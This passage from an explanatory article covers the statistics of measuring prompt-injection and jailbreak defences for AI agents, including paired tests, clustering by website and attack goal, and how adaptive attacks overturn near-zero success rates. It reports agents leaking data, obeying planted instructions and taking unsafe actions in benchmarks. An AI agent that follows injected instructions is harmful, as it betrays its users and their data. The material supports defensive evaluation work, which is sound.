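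The table of intervals shows upper limits of 4.2% to 4.4% for the same result because a two-sided interval allows for a 2.5% error at each end. With zero successes, only the upper end is uncertain, so the one-sided limit of 3.5% is a natural choice. Either is fine as long as the developer states which one they used.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two-sided Wilson limits for tests of several guards, which are programs that screen requests before a model acts on them. The harmful requests in these tests come from the user rather than from planted instructions, but the arithmetic is the same. Against one type of attack, the paper's own guard let through none of 320 harmful prompts, so the upper limit on the share it would let through is 1.2%. A rival guard, TrustAgent, let through none of 176 harmful agent tasks, for an upper limit of 2.1%. TrustAgent also refused 81% of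 the harmless tasks in the same test, so its perfect score on harmful tasks is weak evidence that anyone would want to use it.

### Why overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

In the running example, the Wilson interval is 21.0% to 40.2% without the defence and 9.3% to 24.7% with it. The intervals overlap between 21% and 25%, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the defence might have done nothing, for two reasons.

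The first applies even without pairing. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the rates exceeds about the sum of their half-widths, here 17 points. That is a stricter test than necessary, because chance is unlikely to make one estimate far too high and the other far too low at the same time. For two separate samples, a gap of 12 or 13 points would already be significant, and the measured gap is 14.

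The second reason is that both conditions use the same tasks. Each Wilson interval includes uncertainty about whether these 84 tasks happen to be easy or hard for the attacker. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both rates, so much of that uncertainty cancels out in the comparison.

*McNemar's test* uses this by counting only the *discordant* tasks, those that ended differently in the two conditions. The running example has 22, split 17 to five in the defence's favour. If the defence did nothing, each would be like a coin flip. Twenty-two coins can land in 4,194,304 equally likely ways, and 35,443 of them (0.85%) have five heads or fewer. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.017.

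The intervals and the test are therefore both right. The intervals show how much each rate might change with a different sample of tasks, while the test shows that the defence changed outcomes in one direction more often than chance would explain.

McNemar's test says nothing about the size of the effect, but the same table of outcomes also gives an interval for that. Let $d$ be the share of discordant tasks and $\delta$ the fall in the attack success rate. The standard error of the fall is

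$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}.$$

With $d = 22/84$ and $\delta = 12/84$, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 4 to 25 points. Treating the same results as separate samples gave an interval from 2 to 27 points. Pairing improved precision as much as increasing the number of tasks from 84 to 118 in each condition would have without it. The evidence that the defence works is now stronger, but the interval is still too wide to support the claim that it halves successful attacks.

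As a rule of thumb, Choi and colleagues suggest treating two guards as indistinguishable if their rates on one attack differ by less than the half-width of a single confidence interval, which is up to 5.4 points for 320 prompts and 7.3 points for 176 tasks. This rule doesn't account for the guards having judged the same prompts, so a paired test could sometimes detect smaller differences.

### The discordant tasks carry the information

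McNemar's p-value does not depend on the 62 tasks in the running example that ended the same way in both conditions. A developer could add a thousand tasks on which every attack fails, and the p-value would stay at 0.017. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much a paired comparison can show.

The test also needs at least six discordant tasks to reach the 5% threshold. If all the discordant tasks favour the defence, five give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031. If attacks succeed on only four of 84 tasks without a defence, even a defence that blocks all four can't produce a significant result.

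*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, found a clear difference between a safety prompt and a policy gate, which is a set of rules on which actions the agent may take. Agents took unsafe actions in about 26% of the attack scenarios with the safety prompt alone, and in none of the 240 with the policy gate (upper confidence limit 1.58%). The two defences had different outcomes in 61 scenarios, and the gate did better in all of them. That is about ten times the minimum number of such scenarios needed for a statistically significant result, and a benchmark a quarter of the size would almost certainly have led to the same conclusion.

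A developer can keep just the tasks on which attacks succeeded, but only if they then run both conditions again on those tasks. Some of the 25 successes without a defence were partly luck, and a few of those attacks would fail on a second run without a defence. If the developer reruns only the condition with the defence and compares the result to the original 25 successes, a useless defence will appear to block those few attacks.

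### How many tasks a paired comparison needs

Putting the paired standard error into the sample-size calculation for a 5% test with 80% power gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The answer depends on how often the two conditions disagree. Take a defence that lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 10%. In the best case, the defence only ever blocks attacks and never lets through one that would otherwise have failed. The discordant tasks then make up exactly 10% of the total, and the developer needs

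$$\frac{7.85\,(0.10 - 0.01)}{0.01} \approx 71 \text{ tasks.}$$

If the outcomes with and without the defence are unrelated, the attack succeeds only without the defence on 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of the tasks and only with it on 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%. These discordant tasks make up 26% of the total, so the formula gives about 197 tasks, the same as for two separate samples.

The figure of 71 is a little too low, because the formula uses a bell curve and the exact test needs at least six discordant tasks. A set of 71 tasks would produce that many only 73% of the time, and reaching 80% takes 78 tasks. That is still far below 197, and the only difference between the two cases is how the two sets of outcomes match task by task.

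Real comparisons should fall between these extremes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests with right and wrong answers. For models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's results. At that variance, with the midpoint of 15% as $p$, detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes almost exactly 100 tasks. That is a fair estimate of what a hundred or so tasks can detect, though nobody yet knows whether Wang's pattern holds for attacks on agents.

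Even with pairing, comparing defences takes many tasks when attack success rates are low. For a defence that only blocks attacks, the formula gives 32 tasks to detect a fall from 40% to 20%, 150 for 10% to 5%, 778 for 2% to 1%, and 1,562 for 1% to 0.5%. The last figure is a third of what two separate samples would need, but still far more than any small benchmark has.

### What repeated runs can and can't do

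Running each task several times also makes comparisons on a small benchmark more precise, because some tasks are discordant only by chance. If an attack on a task has a 50% chance of succeeding with or without the defence, a single run in each condition will give different outcomes half the time. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of tasks.

In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points when each model runs each question once, and 7.5 points when each model runs each question ten times. (With the variance corrected to 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) With his original variance, unlimited runs would lower the minimum only to about 6.6 points, so the first ten runs bring most of the benefit.

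Spending the same number of runs on new tasks would make smaller differences detectable. With 1,980 tasks and one run each, the minimum detectable difference would be 4.2 points. But that would require writing 1,782 more tasks, so repeating runs is a sensible second choice for a team that can't do that.

The developer has to average each task's runs and treat the task as a single observation. Choi and colleagues ran their guard three times on the same 320 prompts and based each interval on a single pass because the three passes weren't independent. If they had pooled the passes and counted 960 prompts, the upper limit for zero successes would have dropped from 1.2% to 0.4% without any evidence about new prompts.

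Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. Suppose the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the variance between runs is 1/6. At temperature zero, every task with a chance above 50% always succeeds and every other task always fails. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between tasks triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and more runs can't reduce any of it. The developer would also be testing a different agent from the one that users get.

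How much repeated runs help depends on which kind of noise is larger. Wang found that in paired comparisons the noise between runs usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, gives an idea of the gain for models that score about 50%:

| Method | Smallest measured difference that is significant |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one run | 11 points |
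| Separate samples, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Same questions, one run | 8 points |
| Same questions, many runs averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging removes the noise between runs, so doing both leaves little noise and helps much more than either step alone. These are thresholds for significance, and the true difference has to be about 40% larger than these for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

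The same may not be true of defences, because Wang's data come only from tests of correct answers, where similar models find the same questions hard. Two versions of a warning in an agent's prompt might similarly fail on the same tasks. But a rule that stops the agent from sending e-mail blocks every attack goal that needs e-mail and has no effect on the rest. The benefit then varies widely from task to task, and repeating the runs cannot show how common such goals are among real attacks. Repeated runs are therefore most useful for comparing variants of one defence and less useful for testing a defence that works on only some attack goals.

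### Where the argument holds

McNemar's test, the upper limit for zero successes, the sample-size formula and the Wilson intervals all assume that the tasks are independent. WASP uses each of its 21 attack goals in four tasks, so a defence that blocks one goal may well produce four discordant tasks. If the 22 discordant tasks in the running example amounted to only six independent results, split five to one, the p-value would be 0.22 instead of 0.017.

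*Why Trust Your Agent?* has the same problem because it combines the results of five models on the same 20 scenarios into 100 trials. It acknowledges that these trials aren't fully independent. As a check, it counts how many of the five models each attack fooled and compares those counts scenario by scenario, which brings the sample back to 20.

The argument also needs a large effect in percentage points. On 100 independent tasks, a defence that never makes a failing attack succeed must lower the attack success rate by about eight points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the outcomes with and without the defence are unrelated, a 20% attack success rate must fall by about 13 points for the same chance.

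Larger benchmarks can detect much smaller shifts. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used 728 paired scenarios, derived from AgentDojo, to compare injections in ordinary data with injections in the reply to a question the agent had asked. For OpenAI's o3, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0%, a difference that about two dozen independent pairs would probably have revealed. But when the route of the injection stayed the same and the only change was whether the agent had asked a question, the rates for Google's Gemini models rose by just 2.3 to 5.0 points. If the two outcomes differed in 5% of pairs, detecting a shift of 2.3 points would take over 700 pairs.

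A small benchmark is therefore well suited to testing a first defence for an unprotected agent, but much less useful for improving an agent that already resists most attacks. If attacks succeed 2% of the time, only about two in 100 tasks will produce a successful attack, and it would take about 400 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting even a perfect defence's improvement with McNemar's test.

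## The case for counting websites and attack goals instead of tasks

The figures of a thousand tasks and a hundred tasks both refer to independent tasks. Agent benchmarks contain few of these because their builders create most tasks by recombining a few websites, attack goals and user tasks. A third view is therefore that the number of websites or attack goals matters more than the number of tasks. Under plausible assumptions, a thousand tasks on ten websites provide less information than a hundred tasks on a hundred websites.

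### Why related tasks share an outcome

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study of agents that operate phone apps, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out that tasks within one app share screens, navigation patterns and basic actions, so an agent that can't handle one of these will fail every task that needs it. The same applies to attacks. An agent that can't find GitLab's page for deleting a project won't delete the project, whichever user task it started from. An agent that never follows links in comments will resist every injection inside those links.

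WASP shows how much attack success rates can depend on the website. Kolluri and colleagues ran it on four OpenAI models without a defence and reported the two sites separately. Their rates count an attack as successful if it diverts the agent. The last column below combines the two sites.

| Model | GitLab (48 tasks) | Reddit (36 tasks) | All 84 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 47.2% | 32.1% |
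| o1 | 29.2% | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| o3-mini | 14.6% | 61.1% | 34.5% |
| o4-mini | 25.0% | 52.8% | 36.9% |

Every model did worse on Reddit than on GitLab. The models' overall rates are within five points of each other, but they obscure a reversal in the ranking between the two sites. If WASP had included only GitLab, o3-mini would look like the most resistant model and o1 the least, whereas their positions would be reversed if it had included only Reddit.

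The cause may be the attack goals rather than the website. The 12 goals on GitLab differ from the nine on Reddit, and some may be harder to make an agent attempt. With only two sites and no shared goals, the data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the results of 84 tasks like these are not independent of one another.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A *cluster* is a group of tasks that share a website, attack goal or template, and whose outcomes therefore tend to agree. The *intraclass correlation*, written $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks picked at random from the same cluster. It is 0 when the two outcomes agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

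Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time overall. At $\rho = 0.1$, an attack has a 37% chance of succeeding if another attack from its cluster succeeded and a 27% chance if the other one failed. A developer reading through the results would probably not notice such a weak link. At $\rho = 0.48$, the chances are 64% and 16%.

Even a weak link matters in large clusters, because it applies to every pair of tasks. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single outcome. The variance of the total over a cluster of $m$ tasks consists of $m$ terms of size $\sigma^2$, one for each task, and $m(m-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. The sum is

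$$m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

For independent tasks it would be $m\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision. Kaur shows that at $\rho = 0.1$, clusters of ten prompts have a design effect of 1.9, and clusters of 25 have one of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the number of prompts.

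Grouped by attack goal, WASP's 84 tasks form 21 clusters of four. The correlation within goals has to come from another source, and one candidate is the 0.48 that *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) measured between repeated runs of the same task. The design effect is then $1 + 3 \times 0.48 = 2.44$, so the 84 tasks give about as much information as 34 independent tasks. This is probably too pessimistic, since two tasks with the same goal differ more than two runs of one task do.

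If the website defines the cluster, there are two clusters with an average of 42 tasks. At $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 41 \times 0.1 = 5.1$, so the 84 tasks provide about as much information as 16 independent tasks. The results by site give a rough check on this $\rho$. The standard estimator, which compares the variation between sites with the variation within them, gives about 0.13 for GPT-4o, 0.13 for o4-mini, 0.37 for o3-mini and zero for o1. Estimates from only two sites are very uncertain, but 0.1 looks reasonable given these four.

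An effective sample of 16 is too small for almost any comparison. Even detecting a fall from 30% to zero requires 18 independent tasks per condition under the formula for two separate samples. After zero successful attacks, the upper confidence limit is 3.5% for 84 independent tasks, but about 8% for 34 and 17% for 16. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in an exact formula like this one gives only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the variance and not the whole distribution.

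### Why more tasks per website stop helping

With $k$ clusters of $m$ tasks each, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $k/\rho$ but never exceeds it. At $\rho = 0.1$, two websites are equivalent to at most 20 independent tasks, however many tasks the developer writes for them. The table compares designs at that correlation.

| Websites | Tasks per website | Total tasks | Effective sample size |
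|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 84 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 91.7 |
| 21 | 4 | 84 | 64.6 |
| 84 | 1 | 84 | 84 |

Adding 916 tasks to the two existing sites gains the equivalent of three tasks. Spreading the original 84 over 21 sites gains 48.

The ceiling also sets a minimum number of websites for detecting a given difference. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with separate samples takes 197 independent tasks, so at $\rho = 0.1$ it takes at least 20 websites, no matter how many tasks each one has. With ten tasks per website, it takes 38 websites.

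It doesn't follow that every task should have its own website. A working copy of a site like GitLab takes far more effort to set up than one more task on a site that already runs. If a new website costs $C$ and an additional task costs $c$, the number of tasks per website that gives the most precision for the money is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If a site takes as much work to build as 20 tasks, the best number is about 13 tasks per site at $\rho = 0.1$. The best number is much lower for attack goals, because a new goal needs little more than an instruction and a scoring script. If a goal takes as much work as two tasks and $\rho$ is 0.48, one or two tasks per goal are best. AgentDojo has between 16 and 40 tasks per goal, so it could have compared defences much more reliably with the same number of runs spread over more goals. These work ratios are invented, but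 the best number varies only with their square root, so it is fairly insensitive to them.

### Clustered standard errors

A developer who has already run a benchmark doesn't need to assume a value for $\rho$. The *clustered standard error* takes the agreement within clusters directly from the results. For a single defence, Miller gives a formula equivalent to

$$\sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} r_i\,r_j},$$

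where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error and $r_i$ is the outcome of task $i$ (1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one) minus the overall rate. The sum runs over every pair of tasks that share a cluster. Each product is positive if two tasks from one cluster fall on the same side of the average and negative if they fall on opposite sides. If outcomes within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

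For a paired comparison, the calculation uses the differences $d_i$ instead. A task scores 1 if the attack worked only without the defence, −1 if it worked only with it, and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. Miller's formula for this case simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The developer adds up the tasks' deviations from the overall average $\bar d$ within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. In the running example, $\bar d$ is 12/84, or 0.143. If the defence blocks all four tasks that share an attack goal, their deviations add up to 3.43, which squares to 11.8. The ordinary formula squares the four deviations separately, which gives 2.9. If the defence blocks one of the four, lets one new attack through and leaves two unchanged, the deviations nearly cancel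 and the goal contributes 0.3, compared with 2.1 under the ordinary formula.

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on three language tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last two columns show correlations and effective sample sizes calculated from his results, assuming that all clusters in a test are the same size.

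| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary error | Implied $\rho$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score. Neither the number of questions nor the number of clusters is enough on its own to predict this. Miller suggests that researchers report both numbers, which would be an easy first step for agent benchmarks too.

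In the running example, the paired standard error was 5.4 percentage points. If the differences correlate at 0.3 within attack goals, the design effect is $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$, and the standard error is multiplied by its square root, rising to 7.4 points. The same results then go from fairly convincing evidence to borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05 compared with 0.017 from McNemar's test, which treats the tasks as independent. The 95% interval for the fall now runs from about zero to 29 points.

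### Clustering in agent benchmarks

ClawsBench tests agents in simulated office software (e-mail, calendar, documents, file storage and team chat). It has 44 tasks, of which 24 test for unsafe actions, such as leaking confidential data or obeying an instruction planted in a document. Li and colleagues ran each task five times per condition. Because of the 0.48 correlation between runs, they computed their intervals with a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole clusters. Here the cluster is the task:

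1. Average the five runs of each task.
2. Draw 24 tasks at random from the 24, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and average their rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 23% of runs in its main test, with an interval from 8% to 40%. If the developer had treated all 120 runs as independent, the interval would have been about 16% to 31%, less than half as wide. The wider interval implies a correlation of almost 0.9 between runs of the same task in this condition. So on most tasks the model was either nearly always safe or nearly always unsafe, and running each task five times added little information beyond a single run.

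*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to clustering by website. In this study, five AI agents were the attackers, looking for security flaws in 13 Android apps. Without the apps' source code, they succeeded in 28.8% of 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attack. A bootstrap that resamples apps gives an interval of 14.4% to 46.2% for this rate. A Wilson interval calculated as if the combinations were independent is about half as wide, from 22% to 37%. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 within apps and an effective sample size of about 30.

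In one extreme part of the experiment, the agents attacked from outside the phone, without the source code, and all five succeeded on the same two apps and failed on the other ten. Those 60 results contain no more information about how many apps are vulnerable than 12 results from one agent would. Counting 10 successes in 60 gives an interval from 9% to 28%, while counting two in 12 gives 5% to 45%.

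These measurements suggest that correlations of 0.3 or more are common when agents repeatedly face the same software or task. However, they come from different kinds of clusters, and none of them is a correlation between prompt injections on one website.

Resampling at the wrong level can produce a 95% interval that usually misses the true average. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark with 15 apps, each with several scenarios. Each scenario had several configurations (such as different data or colour themes), and each configuration had several runs. They checked how often 95% intervals contained the true average. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that contained it 17% of the time. Also resampling the configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. They deliberately kept the apps fixed, so even the best of these intervals describes success only on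 those 15 apps.

### Tasks that belong to two clusters at once

Each AgentDojo task pairs a user task with an attack goal, so it belongs to one cluster of tasks with the same user task and another with the same attack goal. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a training method against injections, tests models on all 949 pairs, but these come from only 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals. Clustering by only one of the two ignores the agreement between tasks that share the other.

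Let $U$ be the number of user tasks and $G$ the number of attack goals, with every user task paired with every goal. If $\rho_U$ is the correlation between two tasks that share only the user task, and $\rho_G$ the correlation between two that share only the goal, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{\rho_U}{U} + \dfrac{\rho_G}{G} + \dfrac{1-\rho_U-\rho_G}{UG}}.$$

The Workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 14 goals, which combine into 560 tasks. If both correlations are 0.1, those 560 are equivalent to about 90 independent tasks. The 2024 release had only six Workspace goals, and its 240 tasks were equivalent to about 44 independent ones. The eight new goals added 320 tasks but raised the effective sample size by only 46. Doubling either the user tasks or the goals would now give 1,120 tasks. Doubling the goals would raise the effective sample size to 147, compared with 110 for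 doubling the user tasks, because there are fewer goals than user tasks.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, note that AgentDojo pairs only compatible user tasks and attack goals, so the crossing is incomplete. Their Workspace experiment came close, with 11,182 of the 11,200 runs in a full crossing. They tested whether giving a harmless tool a threatening name changes the attack success rate, and found a fall of 0.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.7 to a rise of 2.5. Their analysis uses 160 combinations of user task and attack goal as clusters, and these come from 40 tasks and only four goals. The interval is fine for those four goals but probably too narrow for attack goals in general.

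A *mixed-effects model* can handle both kinds of cluster together. This regression gives every user task and every attack goal its own unknown offset and estimates how widely the offsets vary. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that debug distributed computer systems, fits such a model to 620 paired outcomes, with one set of offsets for AI models and another for test cases. To compare defences on AgentDojo, a researcher would use offsets for user tasks and attack goals, and also have to let the defence's effect vary from goal to goal. Otherwise the model gives the defence the same effect against every goal, on the scale of the regression.

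The correlations needed for these calculations could come from existing data. A Stanford website hosts public results for 29 systems on the benchmark of Debenedetti and colleagues. The results cover 1,081 items, which equals the 949 tasks plus the 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals on their own. They include GPT-4o without a defence and with four different defences, so a researcher could estimate correlations for paired differences as well as for single rates, which the website doesn't provide. About a quarter of the results are missing, and most of the models date from 2024, but even an imperfect estimate would be better than an assumed 0.1.

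### When there are only a few clusters

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters. The formula estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample, and a sample with only a few clusters often leaves out unusual ones.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks in which each cluster has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. The correlation within clusters varied between benchmarks and averaged about 0.6, which is strong. In small samples, both the textbook confidence intervals and those adjusted for clustering contained the true overall rate too rarely.

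Their alternative is a Bayesian model with the same structure as the simulation. Its two unknowns are the overall success rate and a number that controls how tightly the clusters' rates group around that rate. They draw thousands of pairs of values from the prior and calculate how probable the observed success counts across the clusters are under each pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities and take the middle 95% of the resampled overall rates as the interval. This was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. As in their earlier tests, the simulated data came from the model's own prior, which favours the method.

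This model still works when no attack succeeds, unlike a clustered standard error, which is then zero because every deviation in Miller's formula is zero. But Bowyer and colleagues treat clustered questions and paired comparisons in separate models, and a developer who compares two defences on WASP needs one model that handles both.

Widening the confidence interval is a simpler correction that partly makes up for having few clusters. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out data analyses in several stages, has 15 cases. In a simulation based on its results, a 95% cluster bootstrap interval contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. Replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the *t distribution*, which allows for the small number of clusters, raised this to between 93% and 95%. The intervals grew by only one to three points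 at each end.

In the running example, with the 21 attack goals as clusters, the multiplier is 2.09. The interval for the fall then runs from −1 to 30 points, and the p-value is about 0.07. With the two websites as clusters, the multiplier is 12.7. The attack success rate fell by 22 points on Reddit and by 8 on GitLab, so the interval for the average fall would run from −73 to 104 points, and most of that range is impossible. Two websites are too few to show how much a defence's effect varies between websites. Whether the developer has to treat them as a sample depends on what the result is meant to cover.

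### What pairing cancels

Supporters of small benchmarks can reply that much of this doesn't apply to paired comparisons, which run the same tasks with and without the defence. Reddit may be easier to attack than GitLab, but it is easier in both runs, so the difference in difficulty cancels out when the developer subtracts one result from the other.

The reply is correct about difficulty. Suppose website $c$ has a success rate of $b_c$ without the defence, and the defence lowers it by $e_c$. The difference between the two conditions is then $e_c$, however much $b_c$ varies between websites. If $e_c$ is the same on every website, the differences are uncorrelated within websites, so the design effect is 1 and all 84 tasks count in full. Design effects calculated from the correlation of single outcomes, such as 5.1 for two sites, can therefore be much too large for a comparison of two defences.

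Pairing can't remove variation in $e_c$ itself, and we should expect some. The effect of a rule against sending e-mail, for example, depends almost entirely on how many of the benchmark's attack goals need e-mail. A defence also has no effect on a website where attacks never work, because the success rate there is already zero.

The WASP results show how badly the cancellation can fail, although they compare models rather than defences. All four models faced the same tasks. The attack success rate was 15 points higher for o1 than for o3-mini on GitLab, but 25 points lower on Reddit. The difference between the two models therefore changes by 40 points from one website to the other, which is larger than the gap in difficulty between the websites for three of the four models.

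Another experiment by Karamchandani and colleagues had many more clusters. Agent Security Bench includes 36 harmful tools, many with revealing names such as "DNSPoisoning". When the researchers gave these tools neutral names, the attack success rate for GPT-5-mini rose 11.7 points, from 36.7% to 48.3%. Each version had 540 runs, 15 for each tool. Treating them as two separate samples of independent runs would give an interval from 5.8 to 17.5 points for the difference. The researchers instead paired the results by tool and resampled tools, which gave an interval from 4.4 to 19.1, about 25% wider. It was wider because the new names mattered much more for some tools than for others, which reduced precision by more than pairing improved it.

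How much cancels also depends on whether the developer expresses the effect in percentage points or as a proportion. In the running example, the defence cut successful attacks from 16 to 8 on Reddit and from 9 to 5 on GitLab. The effect in percentage points is almost three times as large on Reddit, but the proportional reduction is nearly the same, at 50% on Reddit and 44% on GitLab. If that pattern held on other websites, saying that the defence halves successful attacks would generalise better than saying that it lowers the rate by 14 points, because the 14-point figure depends on how many tasks come from each site. However, only five attacks still succeeded on GitLab, so the similarity could easily be due to chance.

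Pairing also doesn't help with estimating the attack success rate itself, for example to check that it is below 1%. There is no second condition to subtract, so the estimate still includes all the variation between websites and between attack goals.

Planning a comparison requires an estimate of how strongly the differences between defences correlate within clusters. If that correlation is 0.3 within attack goals, as assumed here, and each goal has four tasks, detecting a true fall as large as the one in the running example with 80% power takes about 180 tasks. That is 45 goals, compared with 21 in WASP. If every task had a separate goal, 93 tasks would be enough.

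## The case that task count is not the main limit

The three views so far disagree about how many units a comparison needs, but all of them treat the measured attack success rate as the right quantity to compare. A fourth view is that it is often the wrong one, in which case a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Suppose the injections in the running example come from a fixed list that someone wrote before the defence existed. The developer measures an attack success rate of 15% with the defence, but an attacker who tried a few variations would succeed on 25% of such tasks. As an estimate of how the defence holds up against that attacker, the result has a *bias* of 10 percentage points, an error that stays the same however many tasks the developer adds. Bias and standard error combine into a typical total error of

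$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + SE^2}.$$

The total error is 10.7 points with 84 tasks and still 10.1 with 1,000. A stronger attack that halved the bias would reduce it to 6.6 points with the original 84 tasks. Supporters of this view would therefore spend money on stronger attacks and more accurate scoring before adding tasks.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its examples are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a chat model comply with a harmful request, but the reasoning also applies to planted instructions. The paper treats every attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the researcher should be able to define. That definition requires a criterion for success, a population of attack goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and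 a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single outcome.

Comparing two rates is then meaningful if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. *Measurement validity* means that each measured rate accurately estimates its probability.

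Poorly chosen test cases can make results invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that a published jailbreak study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were harmless.

Attack goals for agents raise a similar problem, because some attacks do far more damage than others. The five goals behind CAISI's 57% average range from sending a stranger a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. Attacks often succeeded at running a malicious program but seldom at stealing data in bulk. If the harmless e-mail and the malicious program succeed equally often without a defence, then a defence that blocks only the e-mail lowers the average as much as one that blocks only the program.

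### Counting the best of several attempts

The rule for combining attempts can greatly change a success rate. One published comparison gave a new jailbreak method a success rate of 89% and an older method 31%, but the researchers scored the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt for the new method and only a single response for the older one. The two rates can't show which method is better, because if each response has just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

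Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each of 160 unmodified prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times. Under one model setting, 83% of the prompts produced at least one response that was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge.

The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking of defences. In this invented example, the rates are exact and there is no sampling error at all:

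| Defence | Chance of success on each task | One attempt | At least one success in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on every task | 10% | 93% |
| B | 100% on a fifth of tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Defence A is better if the attacker gets one chance, and defence B is better if the attacker can keep trying. Testing on a thousand more tasks wouldn't show which one to use, because that depends on how many chances the attacker will have.

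CAISI's attacks fall between these two patterns. If every attempt at every goal had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have produced at least one success. The average success rate rose only to 80%, so repeated attempts must have helped very little on some goals.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

CAISI also measured how much the result depends on who wrote the attacks. It used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked well in AgentDojo's other three settings, so they weren't just tuned to a few user tasks.

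On 84 independent tasks, a rate of 11% has a standard error of 3.4 points. Changing the attack moved the rate by 70 points, about twenty times the standard error.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, similarly ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Two defences that change the agent's prompt had rates as low as 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% against adaptive ones. The rate for Meta-SecAlign, the training method of Chen and colleagues, rose from 2% to 96%. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes 2,316 tasks per defence, and here the result would not have helped anyone who expects a determined attacker.

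These results don't provide a better ranking, though. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work, and warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable. Attacks succeeded only 71% of the time against one detector, PIGuard, which could mean that it is stronger than the others or that the attack suited it less well.

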